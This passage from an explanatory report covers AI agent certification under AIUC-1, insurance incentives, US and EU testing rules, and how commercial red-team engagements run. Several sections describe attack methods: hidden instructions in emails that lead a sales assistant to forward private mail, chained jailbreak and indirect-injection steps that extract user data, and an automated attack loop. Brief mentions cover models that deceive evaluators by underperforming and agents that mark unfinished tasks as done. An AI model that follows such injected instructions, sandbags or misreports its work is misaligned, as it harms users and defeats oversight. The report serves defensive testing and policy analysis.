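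Quarterly testing is an advantage over an annual audit, but if the vendor replaces the assistant's model the day after a test, customers might use the new model for almost three months before AIUC attacks it. The standard does require the vendor to approve such a change formally and test it internally first. AIUC goes further in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, where it lists a new model version among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess the affected parts of the system.

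### What a certified agent may still lack

AIUC's submission uses the example of an agent that might issue a refund without authority or call the wrong payment tool to show how the requirements work together. Under requirement D003, the vendor restricts the agent to approved tools, caps the rate or value of its transactions and logs each call. Under D004, a third party tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The bank then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

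These checks are sensible, and for a refund agent the cap on transactions may matter most, because it limits the loss even when an attack works. But human approval for sensitive actions is only a "may" in D003, and AIUC calls it a supplemental control. So the sales assistant could earn a certificate without the approval gate on outgoing mail, if its other restrictions satisfied the auditor. The April draft of OWASP's AISVS included a similar gate in Level 1, its minimum for every AI system.

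Some whole requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and giving users a way to pause, stop or redirect the agent (C009). This can be reasonable. An agent that summarises public documents hardly needs a person to approve each summary, and a standard that covers both voice agents and coding agents needs some flexibility. However, it means that two certified agents can have very different safeguards, and the bank has to read the report to find out which ones it is getting.

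OWASP found other weaknesses when it compared AIUC-1 with its own list of ten agent risks. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk published on 25 May, maps the standard's requirements and the risks to each other. It identifies eight priority areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, particularly on the five themes in the table below. The other columns give the closest controls in AIUC's July release.

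| OWASP's theme | Controls a vendor "should" have | Controls a vendor "may" have |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Limits on data access by role or task | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent |
| Runtime containment | Restrictions on the services an agent can reach | Sandboxes, and policy checks before each tool call |
| Architectural monitoring | Logs, and alerts when an agent tries to cross a boundary | Alerts when a tool's definition changes after approval |
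| Supply chain attestation | Documented assessments of model suppliers | Signed models and code |
| Schema controls | Validation of outputs, with safe schemas as one example | Schema checks on what goes into and out of tools |

A schema is a fixed description of what a message can contain. The schema for the assistant's mail tool might allow only one recipient, a subject line and plain text, so a request with twenty forwarded messages attached would fail. Supply chain attestation is verifiable proof of where a component came from and that nobody has altered it.

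By July, AIUC-1 addressed all five themes at least in part, but its most specific measures were optional, so none of the five looks fully covered. The optional measures still help vendors who want guidance, and some of their wording may be older than the crosswalk. But a buyer can't infer from the certificate that the vendor has adopted any of them.

Agent identity is the clearest case. A week after the July release, AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that every agent in a bank's deployment should have "a unique, attributable identity". AIUC's standard lists such an identity only as a "may". Without unique identities, a bank might see from its logs that "the assistant" changed a record, but not which of three cooperating agents did it. If AIUC believes its advice to banks, an obvious next step would be to move this control to the "shoulds".

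### Who chooses the scope and the auditor

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, objects that the standard does not define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore decide what counts as an agent and which tools, data flows and uses the audit covers. AIUC's submission does propose a definition of an agent, and a broader definition of an "agentic system" that includes its tools, memory, permissions and human oversight. Using the broader definition for every certificate would answer part of the objection, though vendors would still choose which product to submit.

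Even if the vendor describes the certificate's scope honestly, it may not match what the bank installs. The vendor might certify the assistant with access to mail and customer records, and the bank might then connect it to the payments system. AIUC itself warns banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and recommends that they check their own deployment. The bank still has to do this check, although the certificate should shorten it.

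The vendor also hires its own auditor. Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged the credibility of SOC audits. An auditor that gives too many vendors a failing result could lose business to a rival. AIUC reviews the evidence before it issues a certificate, which offers some protection as long as AIUC wants strict auditors.

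Zeltser adds that in the safety and society domains, documents alone can satisfy a requirement. The July text supports this most clearly for society, where the two requirements are to "implement or document" guardrails against cyber and catastrophic misuse. The criticism is weaker for safety, because three safety requirements call for outside tests every quarter. One of these tests covers risks that the customer defines, so a bank worried about enquiries wrongly marked as resolved could ask the vendor to include that case, which standard sets of attacks probably leave out.

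### One company in several roles

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

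According to Schellman, AIUC's team also helps the vendor build missing safeguards and then tests the result, which adds to the problem. A tester who advised a client to install a filter has a reason to avoid finding that it fails. Schellman evidently sees this danger in its own work, since it says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant.

The market around the certificate is also small. Fieldguide's certified platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so auditors may use one certified company's software to examine others. The announcement of Fieldguide's certificate includes praise from Schellman's chief executive and from AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani. Each of these companies benefits when more vendors seek certification and buyers trust it, though none of this shows that anyone lowered a standard. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers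 or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. Insurers have funded safety tests before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in the 1890s with backing from fire insurers that wanted to reduce their losses. Insurance could also improve the standard over time. If claims showed that wrong quotes cost more than stolen mailboxes, AIUC would have a financial reason to test for wrong quotes, and better evidence for doing so than a vote among practitioners.

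### When insurance makes a certifier strict

How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear:

cost to AIUC of passing a flawed product = chance that AIUC insures it × AIUC's share of claims × extra claims expected from the flaw

In a hypothetical example, AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying the sales assistant. A flaw in the assistant adds a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million claim during the year, or $100,000 in expected claims. If AIUC insures the product and pays every claim itself, passing the flawed assistant costs it more than twice what it earns, so it has a strong reason to insist on a repair. If only one in four certified vendors buys the insurance, the expected cost falls to $25,000, and passing the flawed assistant becomes profitable. If another insurer also pays 90 per cent of each claim, AIUC's expected cost falls to $2,500.

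With these numbers, insurance makes AIUC strict only if the share of certified products it insures, multiplied by the share of each claim it bears, is more than 0.4. For example, if AIUC bears half of each claim, it would have to insure more than four-fifths of certified products.

AIUC's real share of the risk could be smaller than that. For example, a partner insurer might pay most or all of the claims and give AIUC a commission on the policies. A commission based only on premiums would reward AIUC for selling more policies, while one that shrank when claims were high would restore some of its incentive to be strict. Fear of losing the partner would also restore some of that incentive.

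Even an insurer that bears every loss mainly needs to know how large the risk is. If AIUC found the flaw in the assistant, it could demand a repair, charge an extra $100,000 in premium, or exclude that kind of loss from the policy. Any of these would protect AIUC, but only the repair would protect the bank. AIUC therefore has a stronger incentive to measure risk accurately than to refuse a certificate, and a buyer who sees the same certificate in all three cases can't tell which option AIUC chose.

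Insurance works best for harms that lead to claims. A fraudulent payment has a date, an amount and a victim who wants the money back. An assistant that quietly closes awkward enquiries may drive away many of a bank's customers without anyone filing a claim. A policy also pays only up to its limit. An insurer with a $5 million limit loses the same amount from a $5 million disaster as from a $500 million one, so the policy gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger one.

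The bank can find out some of this by asking whether the vendor bought insurance on the product, what the policy excludes, how much it pays, and which company would pay the claims. A certificate backed by a large policy with few exclusions is much better evidence than a certificate alone, because an insurer stands to lose money if the certificate is wrong.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

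AIUC-1 is too new to have a useful record, so the best available evidence comes from older schemes. The most familiar is PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card payments.

Verizon reported in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years had fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for compliance than it looks, because most companies that hadn't suffered a breach would have failed too. In the same report, about four in five companies failed an interim assessment. Investigators also examine a company much more closely after a breach than an assessor does beforehand. The retailer Target, for instance, had received its PCI certification in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards.

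Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested the certifiers in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). They built a shopping website in which they could plant 35 vulnerabilities related to the standard, and submitted it to six approved scanning services. None fully followed the scanning guidelines, and some certified the site while it still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own simple tool and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

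Their study doesn't measure breaches, but its method is excellent because the researchers knew which flaws the scanners should have found. Someone could test AIUC-1 the same way by submitting an agent with known flaws, such as an approval gate that can be bypassed by calling the mail tool directly. The share of those flaws that the testers and auditors found would be more informative than the number of prompts they sent.

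A certificate can attract less trustworthy companies. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that carried privacy seals with independent safety ratings of the same sites. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argues that this happened because TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Sites with a stricter rival seal did slightly better than average. The ratings covered problems such as spam and unwanted software, not breaches, and website seals in the 2000s involved far less testing than AIUC-1 does. But the study shows that buyers can't assume certified companies are safer than average.

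The most encouraging figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme based on five basic controls, such as installing updates promptly. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Claims are a much better measure than passed audits because they record actual losses. However, organisations choose whether to join, and those that do may already be more careful, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the controls.

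To separate the effect of a certificate from the effect of the kind of company that seeks one, researchers would need to compare similar vendors, such as those that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed, or compare the same products before and after vendors fixed the gaps. AIUC is unusually well placed to help, because it runs the quarterly tests and its insurance business should give it access to claims. It could publish, without naming vendors, whether products that did worse in the tests went on to have more claims. That would show insurers and buyers whether they have good reason to rely on the test results, and show AIUC whether it needs different tests.

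## What laws and public purchasers require of AI testing

Suppose a US federal agency wants to buy the sales assistant next, to answer questions from the public. The agency has more bargaining power than the bank and can include a right to test the product in the contract. A law can require a developer to test its product even if no buyer asks.

The main US federal and EU rules on AI testing don't name OWASP's lists or MITRE ATLAS. The lists can affect what these rules require only indirectly, through guidance, technical standards and the courts.

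| Instrument | Who must test | Against what | Who does the testing | Practitioner list named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US General Services Administration clause | Nobody, but the government may | The government's own benchmarks | The government | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | State-of-the-art protocols and tools | The developer | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | At least four large-scale risks | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | None in its evaluation rules |
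| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures and thresholds set in advance | Usually the provider | None |

### The US government's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other US agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, gave the government the right to run automated assessments of a contractor's AI system at any time. The contractor had to provide the tools for testing the live product in the form government staff used. Testing the product is better than testing the model alone because it also covers the filters and approval steps around the model.

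The assessments could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. They could therefore include a test for prompt injection, such as an email with hidden instructions, but the draft didn't require one. It also didn't require the contractor to commission a penetration test. It did require "reasonable" safeguards for government data, so a contractor that ignored prompt injection could still have broken the contract.

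On request, the contractor also had to hand over documents consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. These included its methods of testing for political bias, but not those for security flaws.

GSA published a revised version for comment in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare found in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the government could still keep its benchmarks, test data and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, but a contractor that receives a poor safety score can't tell whether the product or the test is at fault. The trade association ACT, in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract. GSA could do this without revealing the test questions, which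 would keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

Both drafts also barred a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Commercial testers often count a refusal as a success for the product, but under this rule the same refusal could put the contractor in breach.

GSA issued the clause's final text in late September as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, agents and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency's version of the sales assistant would therefore fall under the clause.

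Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government kept its right to run automated assessments and can now suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the policy caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 per cent of the affected order.

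A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. This rule addresses a common weakness of AI testing, which is that the supplier may replace the model after the test. But in both drafts the seven days started when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never retests the assistant after an update may have nothing to report.

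### The EU's duty to test the most capable models

The EU AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't specify which protocols count, and it doesn't require an outside tester.

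This duty covers the model, not products built on it. If the sales assistant runs on one of these models, the model's developer must test the model, but the vendor that connected the assistant to a mail server has no duty under Article 55 to test that connection.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

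The Code's four risks overlap only slightly with OWASP's. One of them, loss of control, includes misalignment, deception and resistance to being changed, which the OWASP agent list covers mainly under Rogue Agents. Prompt injection isn't one of the four, although testers might use similar techniques to try to defeat a model's safeguards. A model could therefore do well in a careful evaluation under the Code and still follow an injected instruction to forward a salesperson's mailbox to a stranger.

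The Code's rules on how to test are much stricter than GSA's. Evaluators must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly. Evaluation teams need adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, about twice as long as the two-week product test in the first section.

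Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and have expertise in the particular risk. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, so it can't collect the questions for training.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases:

- **The model is no riskier than an earlier one.** The developer must foresee no materially new danger, know of no relevant difference between the models, and show that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. The earlier model may never have had a full assessment itself. One released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.
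- **The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and find none is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But a search could also fail because the developer offered too little money or insisted on awkward terms. The Commission should ask what the developer offered, as well as how long the call was open.

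Developers must test their models even if they don't follow the Code, which is voluntary. Under Article 55, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, they may use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written to support a law. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A developer that uses neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

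The Code's objectives, reproduced on an unofficial website in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The sales assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the same vendor might sell a hiring assistant that is.

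Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidential information. Several of these threats resemble OWASP entries. A hidden instruction in a job application, for example, would probably count as an input designed to make the model err. But the article doesn't cite OWASP or specify which attacks providers should try.

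Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds that they define beforehand. This prevents a provider from lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result, but the provider can still choose an easy one at the start. Most providers of systems for uses such as hiring can assess their own compliance, while outside bodies examine some biometric systems and many AI components of regulated products.

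The EU has postponed all of these requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Audits and disclosure under US state laws

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

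If auditors compare a developer's conduct only with the developer's own safety framework, a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. Audits would provide much better evidence if auditors also had to judge whether the framework is adequate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their use of outside assessors and "industry-consensus best practices", but doesn't require an annual audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published frameworks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to a news item alongside Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

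None of the three state laws uses an OWASP list as its standard. All three apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not normally cover the sales assistant's vendor.

### Government guidance that cites the lists

OWASP and MITRE appear more often in guidance than in law. An early example was the US health department's 2023 advisory, which referred to an unfinished version of OWASP's LLM list.

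The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls on developers to test models and systems before release, and recommends using independent security testers. Its implementation guide refers readers to OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS for help identifying threats. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since published its own versions of both documents. The UK code and the ETSI documents are voluntary. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS are cited in the guidance on how to meet the requirements, so a company could follow the code without using OWASP's list.

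NIST's controls are more loosely connected to the lists. Crosswalks link the controls to OWASP's entries and to MITRE's ATT&CK, but they don't add those entries to NIST's requirements. NIST also hosts Sotiropoulos's slides on the agent list, but that doesn't amount to adopting the list as a standard.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but federal law and policy require agencies to select security controls for their own systems from NIST's catalogue. An agency may therefore have to commission a penetration test under control CA-8 without having to test for each of OWASP's ten risks.

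### How a voluntary list gains legal force

A vulnerability list can become binding when a standard cites it and a law requires companies to follow the standard. This has already happened with OWASP's work on web applications. The 2008 version of PCI DSS, the payment card standard, required businesses to protect their web applications against common vulnerabilities taken from OWASP's guide. If OWASP updated the guide, businesses had to use the new version. A Nevada law that took effect in 2010 required businesses accepting payment cards to comply with PCI DSS, so OWASP's volunteers could change what the law required by publishing a new edition.

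The EU's harmonised standards could do something similar for AI. If a standard for high-risk systems required tests for the OWASP risks, providers would have a strong legal reason to run them. The standard would have to cite either a fixed edition of the OWASP list, which would become outdated, or the latest one, which would give OWASP's voters more power.

OWASP's guidance is less likely to qualify as "best practice" under the EU Code of Practice, which defines the term as what developers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. Agreement among security practitioners isn't enough unless those developers share it. A signatory that relies on a best practice must also be able to justify the choice to the EU's AI Office.

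A vulnerability list can also serve in court as evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done, even if no law cites it. Suppose a prompt injection attack makes an AI sales assistant forward a customer's private messages to a stranger, and the customer sues the vendor. The customer's lawyer could argue that the vendor should have expected the attack because OWASP has ranked prompt injection first on its list since 2023. The vendor could respond with a test report and evidence that it had required approval for outgoing mail.

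This use of the lists doesn't depend on new AI laws. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed that Congress override state AI laws. Kaletka (2026) notes in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* that civil suits and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and sector regulators would remain. Kaletka warns that companies may be at risk if they can't produce technical records such as audit logs and model inventories. A log showing that the approval gate was on that day would probably help the vendor more than a policy requiring the gate.

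Following common practice isn't a complete defence to a negligence claim. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a vendor that tested for all ten OWASP risks could still be negligent if it ignored an obvious danger outside the list. Stricter documents could also raise expectations, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU Code's safety chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

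Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, including red teaming. Companies can also defend themselves by showing that they substantially complied with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. An OWASP Top 10 probably wouldn't qualify, because it names risks without setting out how an organisation should manage them. A company could still use the testing defence if a red-team exercise based on the list found the violation.

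## How a commercial AI red-team engagement works

Suppose the vendor of the sales assistant hires an outside firm to attack it before launch. The two companies agree on what the testers may do, and the testers spend a week or two looking for flaws. The vendor then gets a report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest. The industry has no single official sequence for this. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a manual with eight phases, while the interviews for *Organization Matters* suggest four steps: guess the risks, design the tests, run them and propose fixes. Both schemes involve much the same work.

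### Contract and scope

The contract names the systems the testers may attack. For the sales assistant, these might be the assistant, its mail and database tools, and a copy of the customer database filled with invented customers. The mail server might be out of scope because the vendor rents it from another company, which hasn't agreed to an attack. The rules of engagement cover working hours, whom to call if something breaks, and what the testers must do if they find real customer data.

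The contract should also specify how much the testers will cover. OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing in advance which layers the testers will test (the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents), how deeply, and with how many inputs. Otherwise, a firm that ran out of time after testing only the chat window could still report that it had finished.

Testing firms usually quote for each job, so there is little public information about prices or typical durations. Most of the cost is the testers' time. At a hypothetical rate of $1,800 per tester per day, two testers working for ten days would cost $36,000, plus the cost of running the models.

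The launch date often limits the test as much as the budget does. Eleven interviewees in *Organization Matters* described red teaming that started after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. A serious finding at that stage can delay the launch, which gives the client a reason to prefer a narrow test.

### Pressure to go easy

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. More than half had less than a year's experience. Only two worked for outsourcing firms, which test other companies' systems, and both described pressure to hold back.

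One of the two said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should "let the blue team win" (the blue team is the defenders) to avoid trouble later. The other had tested weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The test had revealed a weakness in the system's architecture that the defenders could not repair.

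Other clients limited the test from the start. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. This kind of test is easy to score, but a bot could pass it and still give dangerous advice without using any of the listed terms.

Two outsourced testers are too few to show how common this pressure is, and long lists of banned terms may be more typical of China than of other countries. But any client that pays for a test and has a launch date has a similar incentive. The contract can help by letting only one named person stop the test and by requiring the report to state when and why it stopped. A bank that read "no critical findings" would then also learn that the attacks had ended on day five.

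### Access and the threat model

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* compares the model versions that testers might receive. A version without safeguards helps the developer learn what the model can do, but it may behave very differently from the finished product. Testing after release covers everything customers use, including the monitoring, but customers are already exposed to any flaws by then. For the sales assistant, the best target is probably the version about to launch, running on a separate copy of the system with the same permissions and filters. The testers would also need two salespeople's accounts to check the limits on access.

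The threat model then determines which attacks the team tries and what it counts as harm. CSET compares this with hiring people to break into a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks, while one that fears con artists gives them files on its staff. Testers with only lockpicks won't find out whether an employee would open the vault for a persuasive stranger. Similarly, CSET notes that a tool that tests whether emails can trick an AI assistant into leaking data doesn't fully cover the risk that the assistant will destroy systems without being attacked.

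Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the possible damage and working backwards to its possible causes. For the sales assistant, the worst outcomes might be leaked messages, false quotes and lost enquiries. A leak could come from a hidden instruction, a salesperson looking at a colleague's records, or an ordinary flaw in the database server. A team that started from a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) would probably look only for the hidden instruction.

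The team can also skip attacks that can't work. For example, some attackers hide instructions in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A small model may not be able to read base64, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of resources to test such a model for this attack.

### Manual attacks

Microsoft's in-house red team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Its account is one of the most detailed descriptions of the work. The team found that simple tricks often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but it often complied when they put the same instructions on an image.

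The team's most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester who found only the first weakness might have rated it minor.

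Another operation found a flaw that didn't involve a language model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which let an attacker reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

For the sales assistant, a reasonable set of tests would include the following:

| Class of test | What the tester does | Example of a failure |
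|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | Tries over several messages to talk the assistant out of its rules | It shows a colleague's customer records |
| Indirect injection | Plants instructions in emails and attachments | It sends private messages to the tester |
| Privilege escalation | Uses a salesperson's account to reach an administrator's tool | It changes a company-wide setting |
| Memory poisoning | Plants false information in one session and returns in another | It quotes the false price a week later |
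| Conventional security | Examines logins, databases and software versions | The tester gets in without using the model |
| Faults without an attacker | Makes a tool fail halfway through a task | It marks the unfinished task as done |

Tests for faults that occur without an attacker are easy to leave out of a security engagement, but they are the most likely to catch the assistant wrongly closing enquiries. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing how agents handle tool errors and partly completed tasks.

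### The automated loop

A person might write a few dozen good attacks in a day. Software can produce and run thousands in a loop:

1. A tester sets a goal, such as getting the assistant to send a customer's messages to an outside address, and supplies some starting attacks.
2. A generator, usually another language model, writes a new hostile email based on them.
3. The software delivers the email to the target and records its reply and every tool call.
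4. A judge decides whether the attack met the goal.
5. If it didn't, the generator receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and writes a new version. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the generator has used up its allowed attempts.

The feedback in the last step lets the software imitate an adaptive attacker to some degree instead of sending variations blindly. The number of runs grows quickly. Testing ten goals with 20 starting attacks for each, five versions of each attack and five runs of each version would take up to 5,000 runs.

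Microsoft built an open-source tool called PyRIT for this work. It includes sets of prompts, converters that disguise them, automated attack strategies and judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple questions well enough, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has relied on experts. For many attacks on the sales assistant, ordinary code would work better than a model or an expert, because it can check whether the mail tool received an outside address. A person or a model would still have to judge whether a quote misled a customer.

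CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming and related evaluation. Eighteen could run tests against a model directly, and the other five only helped testers prepare. More than half of those 18 used AI judges, but none explicitly supported human scoring. CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the documentation.

The tools also limit what a team can look for. Some, such as garak, run a fixed set of prompts designed for one threat model. Others, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, let testers build their own evaluations, but testers have to supply the data and write the code. A firm without good programmers will mostly test for risks the toolmakers anticipated.

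The people interviewed for *Organization Matters* were much less enthusiastic about automation than Microsoft's team. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which interviewees called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. Microsoft may have had better results because it built PyRIT around its own testers' work. One outsourced tester partly automated the work by using ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many variants for the team's attacks.

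### Triage, severity and the report

In triage, the testers work out which alarms are real and what caused them. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of 5,000 harmless runs, they have 100 false alarms to check. They also group findings with the same cause. If 40 emails succeed because the assistant has no approval gate, the vendor has one design flaw to fix, even if a dashboard shows 40 vulnerabilities.

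The testers next rate each flaw's severity, perhaps with CVSS or OWASP's AI version of it. Harmful text is harder to rate than a conventional security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that testers may not know how often a prompt will produce the harmful text, why the prompt worked, or whether other people would consider the result harmful. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record their prompts and the model's responses, usually in a set format. The format commonly includes a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level, so that someone else can challenge the rating later.

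A useful report also states which version the firm tested and what the test left out. CSET warns that summary statistics hide differences between prompts. In the earlier injection test of the sales assistant, for example, the 3 successes in 200 attempts could have come from one email that worked three times or three emails that each worked once. The vendor needs the full log to tell which happened.

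Milliman, an actuarial and consulting firm, built an agent and had the security company DeepKeep attack it. Milliman's paper describes the findings using OWASP's ten agent risks, which makes them easier for outsiders to follow. But DeepKeep also sells software that protects AI systems while they run, so before buying more protection, a client in this position should ask whether it could fix each flaw by removing a permission.

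### Repair and retest

Microsoft's red team only finds flaws, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. An outside firm usually works the same way. The sales assistant's vendor can't retrain a model it rents, but it can remove a tool, add an approval step, install a filter or accept the risk.

In the retest, the firm should repeat the original attacks, try new ones and look for problems the repair has caused. For example, if the new approval window displays text from the incoming email, a stranger could use that text to make a bad message look safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because fixes can introduce new risks.

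There is little good evidence on how many flaws in AI products get fixed. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports figures from Alt Security, a firm that tested software built around the Model Context Protocol. Fixes were available for five flaws that the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix. These figures are the firm's own and aren't detailed enough to calculate a repair rate. Publicly identified flaws may also be more likely to have fixes than the rest, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

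More evidence comes from flaws that AI has found in ordinary software. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding such flaws, Anthropic reported that the number of flaws fell steeply at each stage between discovery and repair. Anthropic or an outside firm had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and check for an existing fix before reporting it. Some of the software's maintainers had little capacity to handle more reports.

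Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The criticism is fair because Anthropic makes the model that found the flaws and supplies the figures. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever.

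These figures suggest that buying more automated attacks won't help a vendor whose engineers already have more confirmed flaws than they can repair. The figures don't measure how often companies fix prompt injection, however. A buyer should ask how many flaws the testers confirmed, how many the vendor fixed and how many of the fixes passed a retest.

### Consultancies, platforms, bounties and competitions

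A vendor can buy testing in several ways, and the method of payment affects what the testers look for.

| | What the vendor pays for | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Testers' time | Finds flaws specific to the product | Covers a short period and depends on who does the work |
| Automated platform | A licence or usage | Repeats many tests after every update | Misses risks its makers didn't plan for |
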